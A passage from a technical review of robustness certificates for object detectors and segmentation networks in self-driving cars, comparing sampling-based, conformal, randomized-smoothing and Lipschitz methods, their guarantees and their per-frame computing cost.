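or zero if this is negative. At most a share u of perturbed images gives an output closer to y than r, so the method cuts a ball of radius r around y out of the region and repeats step two.

If the genuine outputs have a nearest distance of 8 and a furthest distance of 12, C is 2. A bad output at distances 20 and 23 gives r = 2.8, so the method can discard it and its surroundings. A bad output at distances 9 and 14 gives a negative r, so the method can't rule it out and the object stays uncertified.

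Each round of refinement increases both the uncovered share and the failure probability, so Liu and colleagues use only one round. Their settings give 98% coverage with 98% confidence and use 37,000 runs per object, because step three reuses most of its samples from step one.

### Results on eight YOLO models

The main test used 100 COCO images with 527 labelled objects, and the medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. Liu and colleagues also ran each detector on a million random perturbations per object to see which objects were robust to the noise. The percentages below, for four of the models at a required IoU of 0.5, follow from their counts and rates:

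| Model | Largest change per pixel value | Objects robust in a million random draws | Objects certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 1 grey level | 74% | 71% |
| | 2 grey levels | 72% | 62% |
| YOLOv8m | 1 grey level | 71% | 70% |
| | 2 grey levels | 69% | 65% |
| YOLOv5x | 1 grey level | 73% | 70% |
| | 2 grey levels | 71% | 64% |
| YOLOv3 | 1 grey level | 71% | 68% |
| | 2 grey levels | 69% | 59% |

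The method certifies most of the objects that random noise doesn't hide. Across all eight models, at most 1.4% of the certified objects turned out not to be robust. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows 20,000 failures in a million draws.

Liu and colleagues also tested 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, where every certified object was robust. The largest changes in that test were a third and two thirds of a grey level, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On COCO they left out changes above two grey levels because the detectors became too fragile. The method also covers false appearances, in which the detector reports an object that isn't there, by using a different optimization problem in step two.

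### The same guarantee from 194 runs

A much simpler test gives the same formal guarantee for a single object. On each perturbed image, the detector either finds the object or doesn't, so the Clopper-Pearson bound from the classifier certificate applies directly. If the complete detector, including its filter, finds the object in all of 194 random draws, then with 98% confidence it finds the object under at least 98% of perturbations. Finding it in all of 37,000 draws would raise that lower bound to 99.99%.

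The three steps add a margin because step two requires the object to remain in every output in the region, including outputs that weren't sampled. The certificates probably hold for more perturbations than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem doesn't quantify the difference.

This also changes how to read the claim that the method needs far fewer samples than other methods. Liu and colleagues compare their 37,000 runs with more than 11 million for the standard sampling theorem and more than 100 million for DeepPAC, an earlier verification method. The sampling theorem needs that many runs to bound all 25,200 candidate boxes at once. DeepPAC's count grows with the 1.2 million pixel values in the image because it fits a linear model to the network. Neither number of runs is necessary to verify one object.

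### The comparison with median smoothing

Liu and colleagues estimate that randomized smoothing needs 3.9 billion samples. They assume a certified radius six times the noise level, which can be certified only if that many samples all vote the same way. Chiang and colleagues used a radius of 1.44 times the noise level and 2,000 runs, about a twentieth of the 37,000 here.

Liu and colleagues compared their method directly with median smoothing using YOLO11x on 50 COCO images with Gaussian noise. For this comparison, they report IoU bounds but no sample counts. For each object, they measured the gap between each method's lower bound on the IoU and the IoU that remained after projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps in the most damaging direction. They call a smaller gap a tighter bound. At a required IoU of 0.5, the average gap at the lower noise level was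 0.42 for their method and 0.44 for median smoothing. At the higher noise level, the average gaps were 0.54 and 0.59.

These gaps are more informative about attackers than about how tight the bounds are. A bound that held for every perturbation could not exceed the IoU under any attack, but these bounds seem to be mostly higher than the attack's IoU. The baseline in the main experiments takes the lowest IoU in a million random draws. The region in step one should usually give a lower bound than the baseline, and that bound is closer to the attack's IoU, so the attack's IoU is probably lower than both. Plots from a test with other filter settings also suggest this, since they show positive values for the bound minus the attack's IoU.

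In the main experiments, the new method's average gap was 0.42 to 0.53 across the eight models. In the test with other filter settings it was only 0.07 to 0.16, so the gap depends heavily on the set-up. The paper doesn't report how many certified objects the PGD attack made disappear, which would be the most useful number for a carmaker.

Median smoothing bounds the boxes of the smoothed detector, so its gap means little if PGD attacked the original detector in the median smoothing comparison too. The paper also doesn't state the radius of those bounds.

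### Conformal inference on segmentation networks

Hashemi and colleagues apply the same statistical idea to segmentation, using conformal inference. This technique turns a set of sampled scores into a limit that a new score will rarely exceed. For one image, the method draws m random perturbations, runs the network on each and reduces each output to a single score R that measures how unusual it is. It sorts the scores and uses the one at rank ℓ, close to the largest, as the limit R_ℓ. The two-level guarantee is

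Pr[ Pr[ R_new ≤ R_ℓ ] > 1 − u ] > 1 − α.

The inner probability is over a new random perturbation, and the outer one is over the m samples that set the limit. The failure probability α is the chance of at most m − ℓ successes in m trials that each succeed with probability u. With m = 8,000, ℓ = 7,999 and u = 0.001, α is about 0.003, so the coverage is 99.9% and the confidence 99.7%. The slides for an earlier paper by the same group (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues), *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, include a larger example in which 200,000 samples and rank 199,998 give 99.99% coverage with more than 99.9999% confidence.

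A segmenter computes a raw score, or logit, for every class at every pixel. A 720 by 960 frame from CamVid, a set of driving videos, has 8.3 million logits. The method needs one score that covers the whole frame, so it measures how far each logit is from its average, divides that distance by the logit's range in a separate batch of runs, and takes the largest ratio as the score R. If R stays below the limit, every logit stays inside its own interval, so the guarantee holds for all pixels together without a correction for the number of pixels.

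A pixel is robust if the lowest possible logit of its original class is above the highest possible logit of every other class. It is non-robust if another class meets this condition, and unknown if the logit intervals overlap.

### The clipping step

R is the largest ratio among millions of logits, so one unstable logit widens the interval of every other. Suppose one logit varied by up to 1.0 in either direction in the first batch. If a logit elsewhere in the frame exceeds its own range by 60% on a later image, every interval grows by 60%, and the first logit's interval becomes 1.6 in either direction.

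The clipping step applies this widening to a much smaller quantity:

1. Run the network on a first batch of perturbed images, half as many as the calibration set (4,000 for a set of 8,000).
2. Compress the outputs to a small number of dimensions that capture most of their variation, and take the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.
3. Replace every new output by the nearest point of the hull. The clipped output is then inside the hull by construction.
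4. Use conformal inference to bound only the difference between the real output and the clipped one.
5. Add this bound to the hull.

Suppose the difference for the logit in the example was at most 0.05 in the first batch. A 60% excess raises it only to 0.08, and the interval extends 1.08 either way instead of 1.6.

The 2025 paper on this step used clipping to replace a small neural network that the group had previously trained to imitate the segmenter. The small network was often inaccurate, and NNV, the tool that computed its exact output range, ran out of memory when the perturbation covered many pixels. Clipping requires no training and works for perturbations of the whole image. NNV also includes the conformal method. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* explains that the computation this method needs depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its structure.

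The final pixel check loses some of the hull's precision. Suppose the logit for "road" at a pixel varies between 5 and 7, and the logit for "pavement" is always 1 lower. "Road" always wins, but the method marks the pixel as unknown because the lowest "road" logit, 5, is below the highest "pavement" logit, 6. Checking the smallest difference between the two logits over the hull's corner points would certify the pixel without more runs.

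### Results on CamVid and Cityscapes

Hashemi and colleagues tested BiSeNet, a segmenter with 12.5 million parameters, on 200 CamVid images, using 8,000 calibration samples and the clipping step. The test took 18.3 minutes per image on average. One kind of perturbation changed the whole image within an ℓ2 ball, and the other darkened up to 41,472 randomly chosen bright pixels (6% of the frame).

They measured how conservative the method was on a single CamVid image, using a million new random draws. The logits' actual ranges were on average 53% as wide as the certified ones, and the output left the certified region in about three of the million draws, compared with the 1,000 that the guarantee would have allowed.

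On Cityscapes, they used HRNetV2 without the clipping step, which made little difference. They copied the six combinations of noise and threshold that Anani and colleagues used for SegCertify, and set the radius of the ℓ2 ball to the resulting values, from 0.17 to 0.82. The method left 0.06% to 0.08% of pixels uncertified, averaged over 200 images, compared with 5% to 39% for SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify. It took 210 seconds per image.

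For Cityscapes, the paper lists 921 calibration samples, rank 920 and 99% coverage. It gives a confidence of 99.7%, but these settings support 99.9%. The results table credits the SegCertify figures to "Fiacchini and Alamo", whose 2021 article is about linear systems with random disturbances. This is apparently a citation error, with Fischer and colleagues intended, and the figures match those Anani and colleagues measured for SegCertify.

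### The two guarantees side by side

Write f for the original segmenter, g for the smoothed one, and a subscript i for the label at pixel i. Let W be the distribution that the perturbations come from. SegCertify guarantees that

Pr[ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R and every certified pixel i: g_i(x + δ) = c_i ] ≥ 1 − α,

where c_i is the certified label. The conformal method guarantees that

Pr[ Pr_{δ∼W}[ for every certified pixel i: f_i(x + δ) = f_i(x) ] ≥ 1 − u ] ≥ 1 − α.

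| | Smoothing | Sampling the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Network covered | The majority vote over noisy runs | The network as it is |
| Perturbations covered | All of them up to size R | All but a share u of those drawn from W |
| Where the failure probability comes from | The noise in the certification runs | The sampled perturbations |
| Attacker who knows the network | Covered | Not covered |

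Smoothing guarantees that no perturbation within the radius changes a certified label of the smoothed network, while the conformal method guarantees only that a random perturbation will rarely change any certified label of the original network. Like the conformal guarantee, the YOLO guarantee covers only random perturbations, under which the original detector will rarely miss the object.

Hashemi and colleagues restate the smoothing guarantee in the same slightly too strong form as Fischer and colleagues.

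### An attacker in the uncovered share

Suppose a network labels a pedestrian correctly unless ten particular pixel values are all at least 0.9 grey levels brighter than in the clean image, in which case it returns "road". Random noise that is uniform between −1 and +1 grey levels raises any one of these values that far with probability 0.05, and all ten with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A million random draws would almost certainly not include a failure, so the sampling method would certify the pedestrian with nearly perfect coverage.

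An attacker who knows the network can raise these ten values by one grey level each, a change with an ℓ2 norm of only 0.012, and the network no longer finds the pedestrian. The certificate was still correct, because the attacker's image belongs to the tiny share of perturbations that it doesn't cover, but an attacker can choose that image every time.

Smoothing the same network with σ = 0.25 gives the opposite result. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, so each of the ten values is bright enough almost half the time, but all ten are bright enough at once in only about 0.09% of runs. The smoothed network returns "person" with about 99.9% of the vote, which gives a radius of about 0.78 before any allowance for sampling error. The attack that defeats the original network has no effect on the vote. Both certificates are true, but only the second helps against this attacker,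 and only if the car acts on the vote.

Real networks don't contain a trigger this simple, but they have many directions in which a small change does a lot of damage. Random noise hardly ever points in one of them. A random perturbation from an ℓ2 ball spreads almost evenly over all the pixel values. On a Cityscapes frame with 6.3 million values, a uniform draw from the ball of radius 0.17 changes each value by about 0.02 grey levels, and a draw from the ball of radius 0.82 changes each by about 0.08. Changes this small rarely affect a label unless two classes are nearly tied.

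The Cityscapes results fit this explanation. When the radius increases almost fivefold, the share of uncertified pixels rises only from 0.064% to 0.076%. These are probably pixels where the network's prediction was uncertain even without noise.

The percentages in that comparison therefore measure different things. Hashemi and colleagues describe their unknown pixels as conceptually equivalent to SegCertify's abstentions, but acknowledge that the guarantees differ. SegCertify abstains on a pixel when noise of 64 grey levels or more splits the votes too evenly, whereas the conformal method leaves a pixel uncertified when noise of less than a tenth of a grey level might change its label. An attacker with a budget of 0.17 may be able to relabel many of the other 99.9% of pixels, and the method gives no information about how many.

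A fairer comparison would be to attack the original network within the same ℓ2 ball and count the certified pixels whose predicted labels change. The result would be an estimate from one attack, not a proof, but it would show how reliable the conformal certificate is against an attacker.

### Why the researchers prefer their guarantee

Both groups stress that their guarantee applies to the network people actually use. Liu and colleagues also argue that a network is acceptable in practice if it withstands common perturbations, such as sensor noise, with high probability, and that demanding robustness to every perturbation in a neighbourhood often greatly reduces performance. The smoothing results support the second point, since median smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision on clean images by about a third. The sampling methods cause no such loss because they do not change the network.

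Hashemi and colleagues add that deterministic tools ran out of memory on their segmenters, so only a probabilistic guarantee was possible. They also present the small number of uncertified pixels as an advantage.

The argument from sensor noise is sound as long as the sampled noise resembles the sensor's. Independent uniform noise on every pixel value is a poor model of a camera, whose noise depends on brightness and whose lens can blur or collect dirt. However, Liu and colleagues' theorem holds for any distribution that an engineer can sample independently. In a small test of false appearances with YOLO11x on ten images, they also tried Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which changes a few random pixel values. The theorem would also cover samples from a simulator of rain or glare, whereas smoothing would need a separate argument for each effect.

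Neither group claims to have solved the problem of attackers. Liu and colleagues list the assumed distribution as a limitation of the whole approach. Hashemi and colleagues suggest replacing conformal inference with a robust version that also covers shifts in the distribution. That would help if the real noise differs somewhat from the sampled noise, but such methods only cover distributions close to the original one, and an attacker who sends the same carefully chosen image every time produces a distribution very far from it.

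## The time per frame, measured and set against a camera's frame rate

A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. Published smoothing certificates for Cityscapes took between one and twenty minutes per image, and *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, 2026) concluded that this makes real-life deployment impossible. Much of the measured time comes from slow statistical code that a better program could avoid, but running the network on noisy copies of the image still takes far too long for a car.

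### Measured times

Fischer and colleagues measured the HRNetV2 times in the first four rows below. The rest come from Massena and colleagues, who quote the localized smoothing time from its original paper.

| Method | Image size | Noisy runs | Time per image | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, HRNetV2 at quarter scale | 1,024 × 2,048 | 100 | 70 s | RTX 2080 Ti |
| SegCertify, HRNetV2 at full scale | 1,024 × 2,048 | 100 | 93 s | RTX 2080 Ti |
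| SegCertify, HRNetV2 at quarter scale | 1,024 × 2,048 | 500 | 229 s | RTX 2080 Ti |
| SegCertify, HRNetV2 at six scales, each also mirrored | 1,024 × 2,048 | 100 | 1,041 s | RTX 2080 Ti |
| SegCertify, DeepLabV3 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 80 | 62 s | A100 |
| SegCertify, DeepLabV3 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 120 | 63 s | A100 |
| Localized smoothing, DeepLabV3 | 512 × 1,024 | 153,600 | 1,204 s | – |
| Lipschitz-constrained DeepLabV3 | 1,024 × 1,024 | none | 0.1 s | A100 |

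One unsmoothed run of HRNetV2 took 0.52 seconds at full scale and 0.37 seconds at quarter scale. The conformal method of Hashemi and colleagues samples the original network instead of smoothing it, but it is no faster, at 210 seconds per Cityscapes image.

The SegCertify times include a lot of time spent outside the network. Fischer and colleagues spent about 30 seconds per image computing p-values, one for each pixel, and only 0.1 seconds on Holm's correction. A p-value depends only on the number of votes, the number of runs and the threshold. With 100 runs there are 101 possible vote counts, so a program could compute 101 p-values once and look up the right one for each pixel. Fischer and colleagues note that they didn't optimise their code for speed.

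On the faster A100 card, computing the statistics takes up nearly all the time. Massena and colleagues measured 60.3 seconds for 60 runs and 63.3 seconds for 120 runs at the same radius. A straight line through their four measurements gives about 0.05 seconds per run and a fixed 57 seconds per image. They acknowledge that computing the p-values takes part of the time and that this part depends on the image size. With a lookup table, 120 runs would take about 6 seconds instead of 63.

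Each run could also be faster. At quarter scale, HRNetV2 processes a sixteenth of the pixels, yet a run takes 70% as long as at full scale. Most of the time must therefore be spent on steps that don't depend on the network's input size, probably including enlarging the score maps to the full frame. In the localized smoothing experiment, 153,600 runs of DeepLabV3 on half-scale frames took 1,204 seconds, or about 8 milliseconds per run.

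DenoiseCertify runs a second large network, the denoiser, for every vote, so 100 votes take 100 runs of the denoiser and 100 of the segmenter. At σ = 1.0, the multi-step version starts from step 258 of the diffusion process, so 100 votes take 25,800 runs of the denoiser.

### A frame budget at 30 frames a second

The table below gives the number of network runs each method needs to process every frame from one camera. The last column gives the time available for each run if a single chip does them one after another.

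| Method | Runs per frame | Runs per second | Time available per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or Lipschitz-constrained network | 1 | 30 | 33 ms |
| Demasked Smoothing, recovery mode | 5 | 150 | 6.7 ms |
| SegCertify, τ = 0.75 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.33 ms |
| ObjectSeeker | 121 | 3,630 | 0.28 ms |
| SegCertify, τ = 0.95 | 500 | 15,000 | 0.067 ms |
| Median smoothing | 2,000 | 60,000 | 0.017 ms |
| Localized smoothing | 153,600 | 4.6 million | 0.0002 ms |

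(SegCertify also needs 10 runs to choose the candidate classes, and Demasked Smoothing has to run an inpainting network.)

Noisy runs are independent of each other, so a car could spread them over many chips. At 0.52 seconds per run, 3,000 runs a second would need about 1,560 RTX 2080 Ti cards. At the A100 speed of 0.05 seconds it would take about 160 cards, and at the 8 milliseconds of the localized smoothing experiment about 24. Better engineering therefore greatly reduces the number of cards, but 24 data-centre cards are still far too many for one camera, and a self-driving car has several. Median smoothing needs 20 times as many runs. Lébé and colleagues cite its 2,000 runs per detection as the reason it is hard to use where latency is critical.

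Chips that fit in a vehicle are slower than these cards. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* tested a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. It took 33.3 seconds to run SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, 100,000 times on images of 32 by 32 pixels. That is about 3,000 runs a second, the rate SegCertify needs on full Cityscapes frames, which have 2,048 times as many pixels. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the Jetson could process about 1.5 full frames a second with this small network, and a chip ten times as fast could process about 15.

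Delay is a separate problem from throughput. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in the 93 seconds that SegCertify took at full scale. Even if certification needed only 100 runs at 8 milliseconds each, the car would travel 11 metres before the label map was ready.

### Why certifying offline does not remove the cost

A carmaker could run the certification in a data centre before selling the car. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) describes a procedure in which engineers collect images that represent the conditions the car is designed for, certify each one, compare the radii with an acceptance criterion, and repeat the process whenever the network changes. Certifying 10,000 frames at 93 seconds each takes about 11 days on one graphics card, which is manageable.

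However, the results apply to the smoothed network, so the car still has to act on the majority vote, which requires running the network on noisy copies of every live frame.

Predicting labels takes fewer runs than certifying a radius, but still too many to keep up with a camera. Fischer and colleagues use SegCertify for both and suggest a larger α and fewer runs when speed matters. Even with the threshold at one half, which certifies no radius, a full frame needs at least 31 runs for 99.9% confidence in all its labels, because 0.5³¹ is just below 0.001 divided by the number of pixels. At 30 frames a second that is 930 runs a second, and a pixel gets a label only if all 31 runs give it the same class.

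Dropping the statistical test and taking a plain majority over ten runs would be faster still, but it weakens the defence during an attack. Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian has a vote share of 0.90 for "person" at σ = 0.25. A perturbation of norm 0.17 can lower this share to 0.73. The smoothed network's label is still "person", as the theorem guarantees. But if all the other votes go to "road", then "road" wins at least six of the ten votes in about 3% of frames and ties in another 8%. Without the attack, "road" would win in about 0.01% of frames.

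An offline certificate also covers only the images within its radius of one stored image, and a new camera frame is never that close to a stored one. Offline results can therefore estimate how often live frames would be certifiable, but certifying a particular live frame takes the full number of model runs in the car.

### Certifying in one pass with a Lipschitz bound

Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by limiting how sensitive the network is. A network f is L-Lipschitz if

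‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every image x and perturbation δ. A perturbation of norm ε can then move the network's whole output, with all the scores of all the pixels taken as one long vector, by at most Lε.

Computing the smallest valid L for an ordinary deep network is intractable, so the bound is built into the network. Each linear layer's weights keep its constant at most 1, and the constants of successive layers multiply, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. The network rescales the points where its branches join, and it replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the features, with a version that only shifts them. The design excludes transformers because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz.

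The certificate for one pixel follows from the gap m between its two highest scores. To change the label, the attacker has to close this gap. The cheapest way is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the runner-up by m/2, a movement of norm m/√2. The pixel's certified radius is therefore

R = m / (√2 L).

With L = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the radius is 0.14. The network has already computed the scores, so calculating the radius takes almost no extra time.

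Massena and colleagues give the attacker one budget, ε, for the whole frame, as the collective certificates do. Changing two pixels' labels requires movements in separate parts of the output vector, so their squared norms add. To bound the number of pixels the attacker can change, they sort the pixels from smallest radius to largest and count how many squared radii they can add before the total exceeds ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.001, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could change 10,000 of them, about 1% of a frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This count is an upper bound, because the attacker may not be able to produce every output movement of the allowed size.

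The same sum works for a single object and doesn't require the true labels, so a car could compute it on a live frame. If a pedestrian covers 46 by 46 pixels, each with a radius of 0.005, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.005 × √1,905, or 0.22, to change 90% of them. This benefit comes from the bound on the output as a whole, so it holds even though the pixels are next to each other. The collective certificate from localized smoothing gives no such benefit inside one grid cell.

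### Lipschitz certificates against SegCertify on street scenes

Massena and colleagues compared their Lipschitz network with SegCertify applied to an ordinary DeepLabV3 trained with noise. They evaluated their network on the whole Cityscapes test set and SegCertify five times on 100 images.

| Radius | Method | Runs | Correct and certified pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
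| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

They conclude that smoothing needs about 600 times as long to match the Lipschitz network. Most of that time is the 57 seconds spent computing p-values. The noisy runs alone would take SegCertify 4 to 6 seconds, roughly 40 to 65 times as long as the Lipschitz network takes.

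Smoothing also has a larger lead at radius 0.10 than the table shows. A certificate for radius 0.17 also holds at 0.10, so with 120 runs SegCertify certifies at least 84.8% at 0.10, 3 points more than the Lipschitz network. At 0.17 its lead is 7.5 points.

The percentages also measure different things. SegCertify identifies the pixels it certifies, while the Lipschitz figure is only a count, so an attacker may choose which pixels make up the other 18%. But the Lipschitz guarantee holds with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence, and it covers the network that the car actually runs.

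To find out why smoothing does better, Massena and colleagues compared SegCertify with the Lipschitz bound on the same Lipschitz network. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs to beat the bound and took about 2,000 times as long. The test used pet photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, a radius of 0.1 and α = 0.01. Computing p-values for only 16,384 pixels takes little time, so most of the extra time went into running the network. The result suggests that smoothing did better on Cityscapes with 120 runs because it could use a more accurate, unconstrained network, not because its bound is tighter. But street scenes are much more complex than pet photographs, so the number of runs smoothing needs to beat the bound could well be different there.

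The Lipschitz constraint lowers accuracy. A Lipschitz DeepLabV3 trained for accuracy alone labelled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, with an mIoU of 52%, compared with 94.4% and 65% for the unconstrained version. The Lipschitz network was still too brittle for useful certificates, so the certified one was trained with a setting that gives up more accuracy for wider gaps between scores.

Small objects suffer most. Massena and colleagues computed the lowest IoU that an attacker could force on the "person" class, allowing the attacker both to erase people and to invent them:

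| Attack budget | Lowest possible IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 32% |
| 0.025 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.10 | 4% |

At the budget where 82% of all pixels are certified, the guarantee for people is close to zero. A budget of 0.01 is a change of less than 3 grey levels to a single pixel value. These are lower limits from a pessimistic bound. A real attack would probably do less damage, but the certificate guarantees only the lower limit. On 500 of the pet images, the strongest of three attacks came close to the bound at small budgets, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The pattern is similar for a Lipschitz network that marks bowel polyps in medical images. At a budget of 0.1, the bound allows an attacker to hide up to 61% of the polyp pixels.

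"Real time" also needs some qualification, because a tenth of a second per image is 10 frames a second, and that is on a data-centre card. Still, this is the only one of these segmentation certificates that a car could plausibly run, since a faster chip or a smaller network would have to make it 3 times faster, while the others would need a speedup of several hundred times.

### LipSSD, a detector with the constraint but no certificate

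Lébé and colleagues applied the same idea to SSD, an object detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass. They chose SSD partly because its layers are easier to constrain than those of YOLO or transformers. Training LipSSD, the constrained version, takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, but running it takes no longer because the finished weights go into standard layers.

On KITTI, whose classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian, LipSSD has a mean AP of 76.8% without an attack, against 79.8% for the ordinary detector. Under an attack on the box positions with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, LipSSD kept 70.4% and the ordinary detector 27.5%. At a budget of 3.0, they kept 48.9% and 7.0%. The gap without an attack is much larger on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, where LipSSD's mean AP is 56.6%, against 78.7% for the ordinary detector.

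These numbers come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate would need a bound on the whole list of boxes, but Lébé and colleagues left the box edges unconstrained because nobody yet knows how well Lipschitz networks can predict edge positions. The class scores have a bound (one pooling layer triples it), so the formula for a pixel would give a radius for each candidate box's label. But an attacker could still move the box without limit, and a moved box could make non-maximum suppression delete its neighbours.

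A certified Lipschitz detector would also have to constrain the box edges and show that the filter can't lose the object for any output within the bound. Liu and colleagues solve the filter problem for YOLO with an optimization solver, which takes 4.9 seconds per object. Combining the two methods seems the most direct route to a detector that certifies in one pass, but the solver would have to become far faster.

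### Fewer runs for a smaller radius

Other researchers keep smoothing and try to reduce the number of runs. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng found that cutting the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 100 typically shrinks the certified radius by only about 20%. They approximate the expected radius after n runs as

σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)),

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. With a true vote share of 0.9, this gives 1.27σ for 100,000 runs, 1.13σ for 1,000 and 0.87σ for 100. The first cut saves 99% of the work for 11% of the radius, but the second costs another 23%.

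The formula only predicts the radius, and the certificate still uses the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. After a first batch of runs, an engineer can also use the formula to predict how much larger the radius could become with unlimited runs, and stop if even that radius would miss the acceptance criterion.

Seferis and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, for which 100,000 runs had been the norm. Segmentation has far fewer runs to cut, because SegCertify's 100 runs at τ = 0.75 are already close to the minimum of 75 for a full frame. That minimum rises with the threshold and the number of pixels. Massena and colleagues' results with 60 runs show the effect of working near the minimum.

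Median smoothing leaves more room to reduce the number of runs. With the σ and radius that Chiang and colleagues used, a confidence of 99.999% per limit requires at least 148 runs instead of 2,000. At 148 runs, the limits are the smallest and largest outputs seen, so a box that goes missing in a single run gets no upper limit. With 300 runs, a box can be missing in 5 of them (1.7%) and still get an upper limit, compared with about 5% at 2,000 runs. At 300 runs per frame, a camera would need 9,000 runs a second instead of 60,000. The resulting loss in certified AP would be worth measuring, since detectors often lose boxes under noise.

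*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu et al., 2025) extends the sample-saving result to models that take an image and a text prompt and produce text. A second model sorts the answers into a few classes, such as "harmful" and "harmless" or a robot's commands, and the certificate allows for that model's errors as long as it is wrong less than half the time. A similar vote on a car's decision, such as whether to brake, would involve one test per frame instead of two million, which would lower the minimum from 75 runs to 25 at τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. But each run would include the whole driving system, and the certificate would cover only the decision, not the map of the road it is based on.

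### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

An easy image doesn't need 100,000 runs, but with an ordinary confidence bound it is invalid to check the votes after every few runs and stop once the bound is high enough. The bound fails with probability α at each check, so repeated checks give many chances to stop when the votes are high by chance.

Voracek (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every sample, and the chance that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most α, so the engineer can stop sampling at any time. In the Laplace-bridged paper's comparison, such a test cut the time per ImageNet image from 124 to 25 seconds, and per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy.

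The drawback is that the running time is unpredictable. Images whose vote share is close to the threshold take the longest, and a car's vision system must be designed for the slowest frame rather than the average one.

Stopping early can save only a little time in segmentation. No valid test, sequential or not, can certify a pixel on a full frame at τ = 0.75 after fewer than 75 unanimous votes, so stopping early can save at most a quarter of SegCertify's 100 runs. At τ = 0.95 the minimum is 419 of 500 runs, a saving of at most 16%. Each run produces a vote for every pixel, so stopping early at the easy pixels saves nothing while others are undecided. With a confidence sequence, the system could stop once most pixels have passed and leave the rest blank.

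### Reusing the runs of a related network

The network in a car is often a compressed version of the trained one, with its weights rounded to 8 bits (quantization) or its smallest weights removed (pruning). A certificate for the original network doesn't cover the compressed one. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to transfer the certificate without certifying the compressed network from scratch.

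One method certifies a compressed network by running it on some of the same noisy images that certified the original and counting how often the two networks disagree. This gives an upper bound ζ on the probability of disagreement. If the original's top class has a vote share of at least p, the compressed network's share for that class is at least p − ζ, so its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). For ResNet classifiers with 8-bit weights, ζ averaged 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. If p is 0.90 and ζ is 0.01, the radius shrinks by about 4%.

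The method saves samples because a probability near zero is easier to estimate than one near 0.5. Estimating a probability to within 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true value is 0.05, but 216,900 if it is 0.5. Storing the random seeds and the original network's answers halves the work again. The method was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying from scratch. The new certificate can fail if either estimate is wrong, so the two failure probabilities add up.

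This helps only offline, because it reuses stored answers for images that have already been certified, and a live frame has none. Ugare and colleagues evaluated it on classifiers, and the benefit would probably be smaller for segmenters. Their algorithm reverts to ordinary sampling when the original vote share is close to 1, because reuse brings no advantage there. Pixels of road, sky and buildings have shares close to 1, and a frame needs enough runs for the pixels that require the most.

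### Replacing the noisy runs with a formula

Laplace-bridged smoothing makes the largest claims. The method runs the network on the clean image and also computes the derivative of its features, which shows how a small change to the image would change them. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Treat the network as linear around the image, so that Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores, with a variance that a formula gives.
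2. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which is far cheaper than running the network, and count how often each class comes out on top.
4. Put the count into the Clopper-Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

On an A100, this cut the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 124 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. The time fell from 92 to 2.8 seconds for a ResNet-110 classifier on the Jetson, and from 691 to 1.4 seconds for SqueezeNet on a Raspberry Pi 4.

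The trouble is that the Clopper-Pearson bound in step 4 covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. It doesn't cover the errors of steps 1 and 2. The paper bounds the error of step 2, but only up to an unspecified constant and for small noise on the scores, and the certified radius makes no allowance for it. The ImageNet results at σ = 0.5 show that the errors are large:

| Method | Base network trained on noise | Correct and certified at radius 0.5 | Time per image |
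|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, 100,000 runs | yes | 45.4% | 124 s |
| Sequential test | yes | 45.6% | 25 s |
| Ordinary smoothing, 100,000 runs | no | 0.2% | 124 s |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | no | 58.2% | 11 s |

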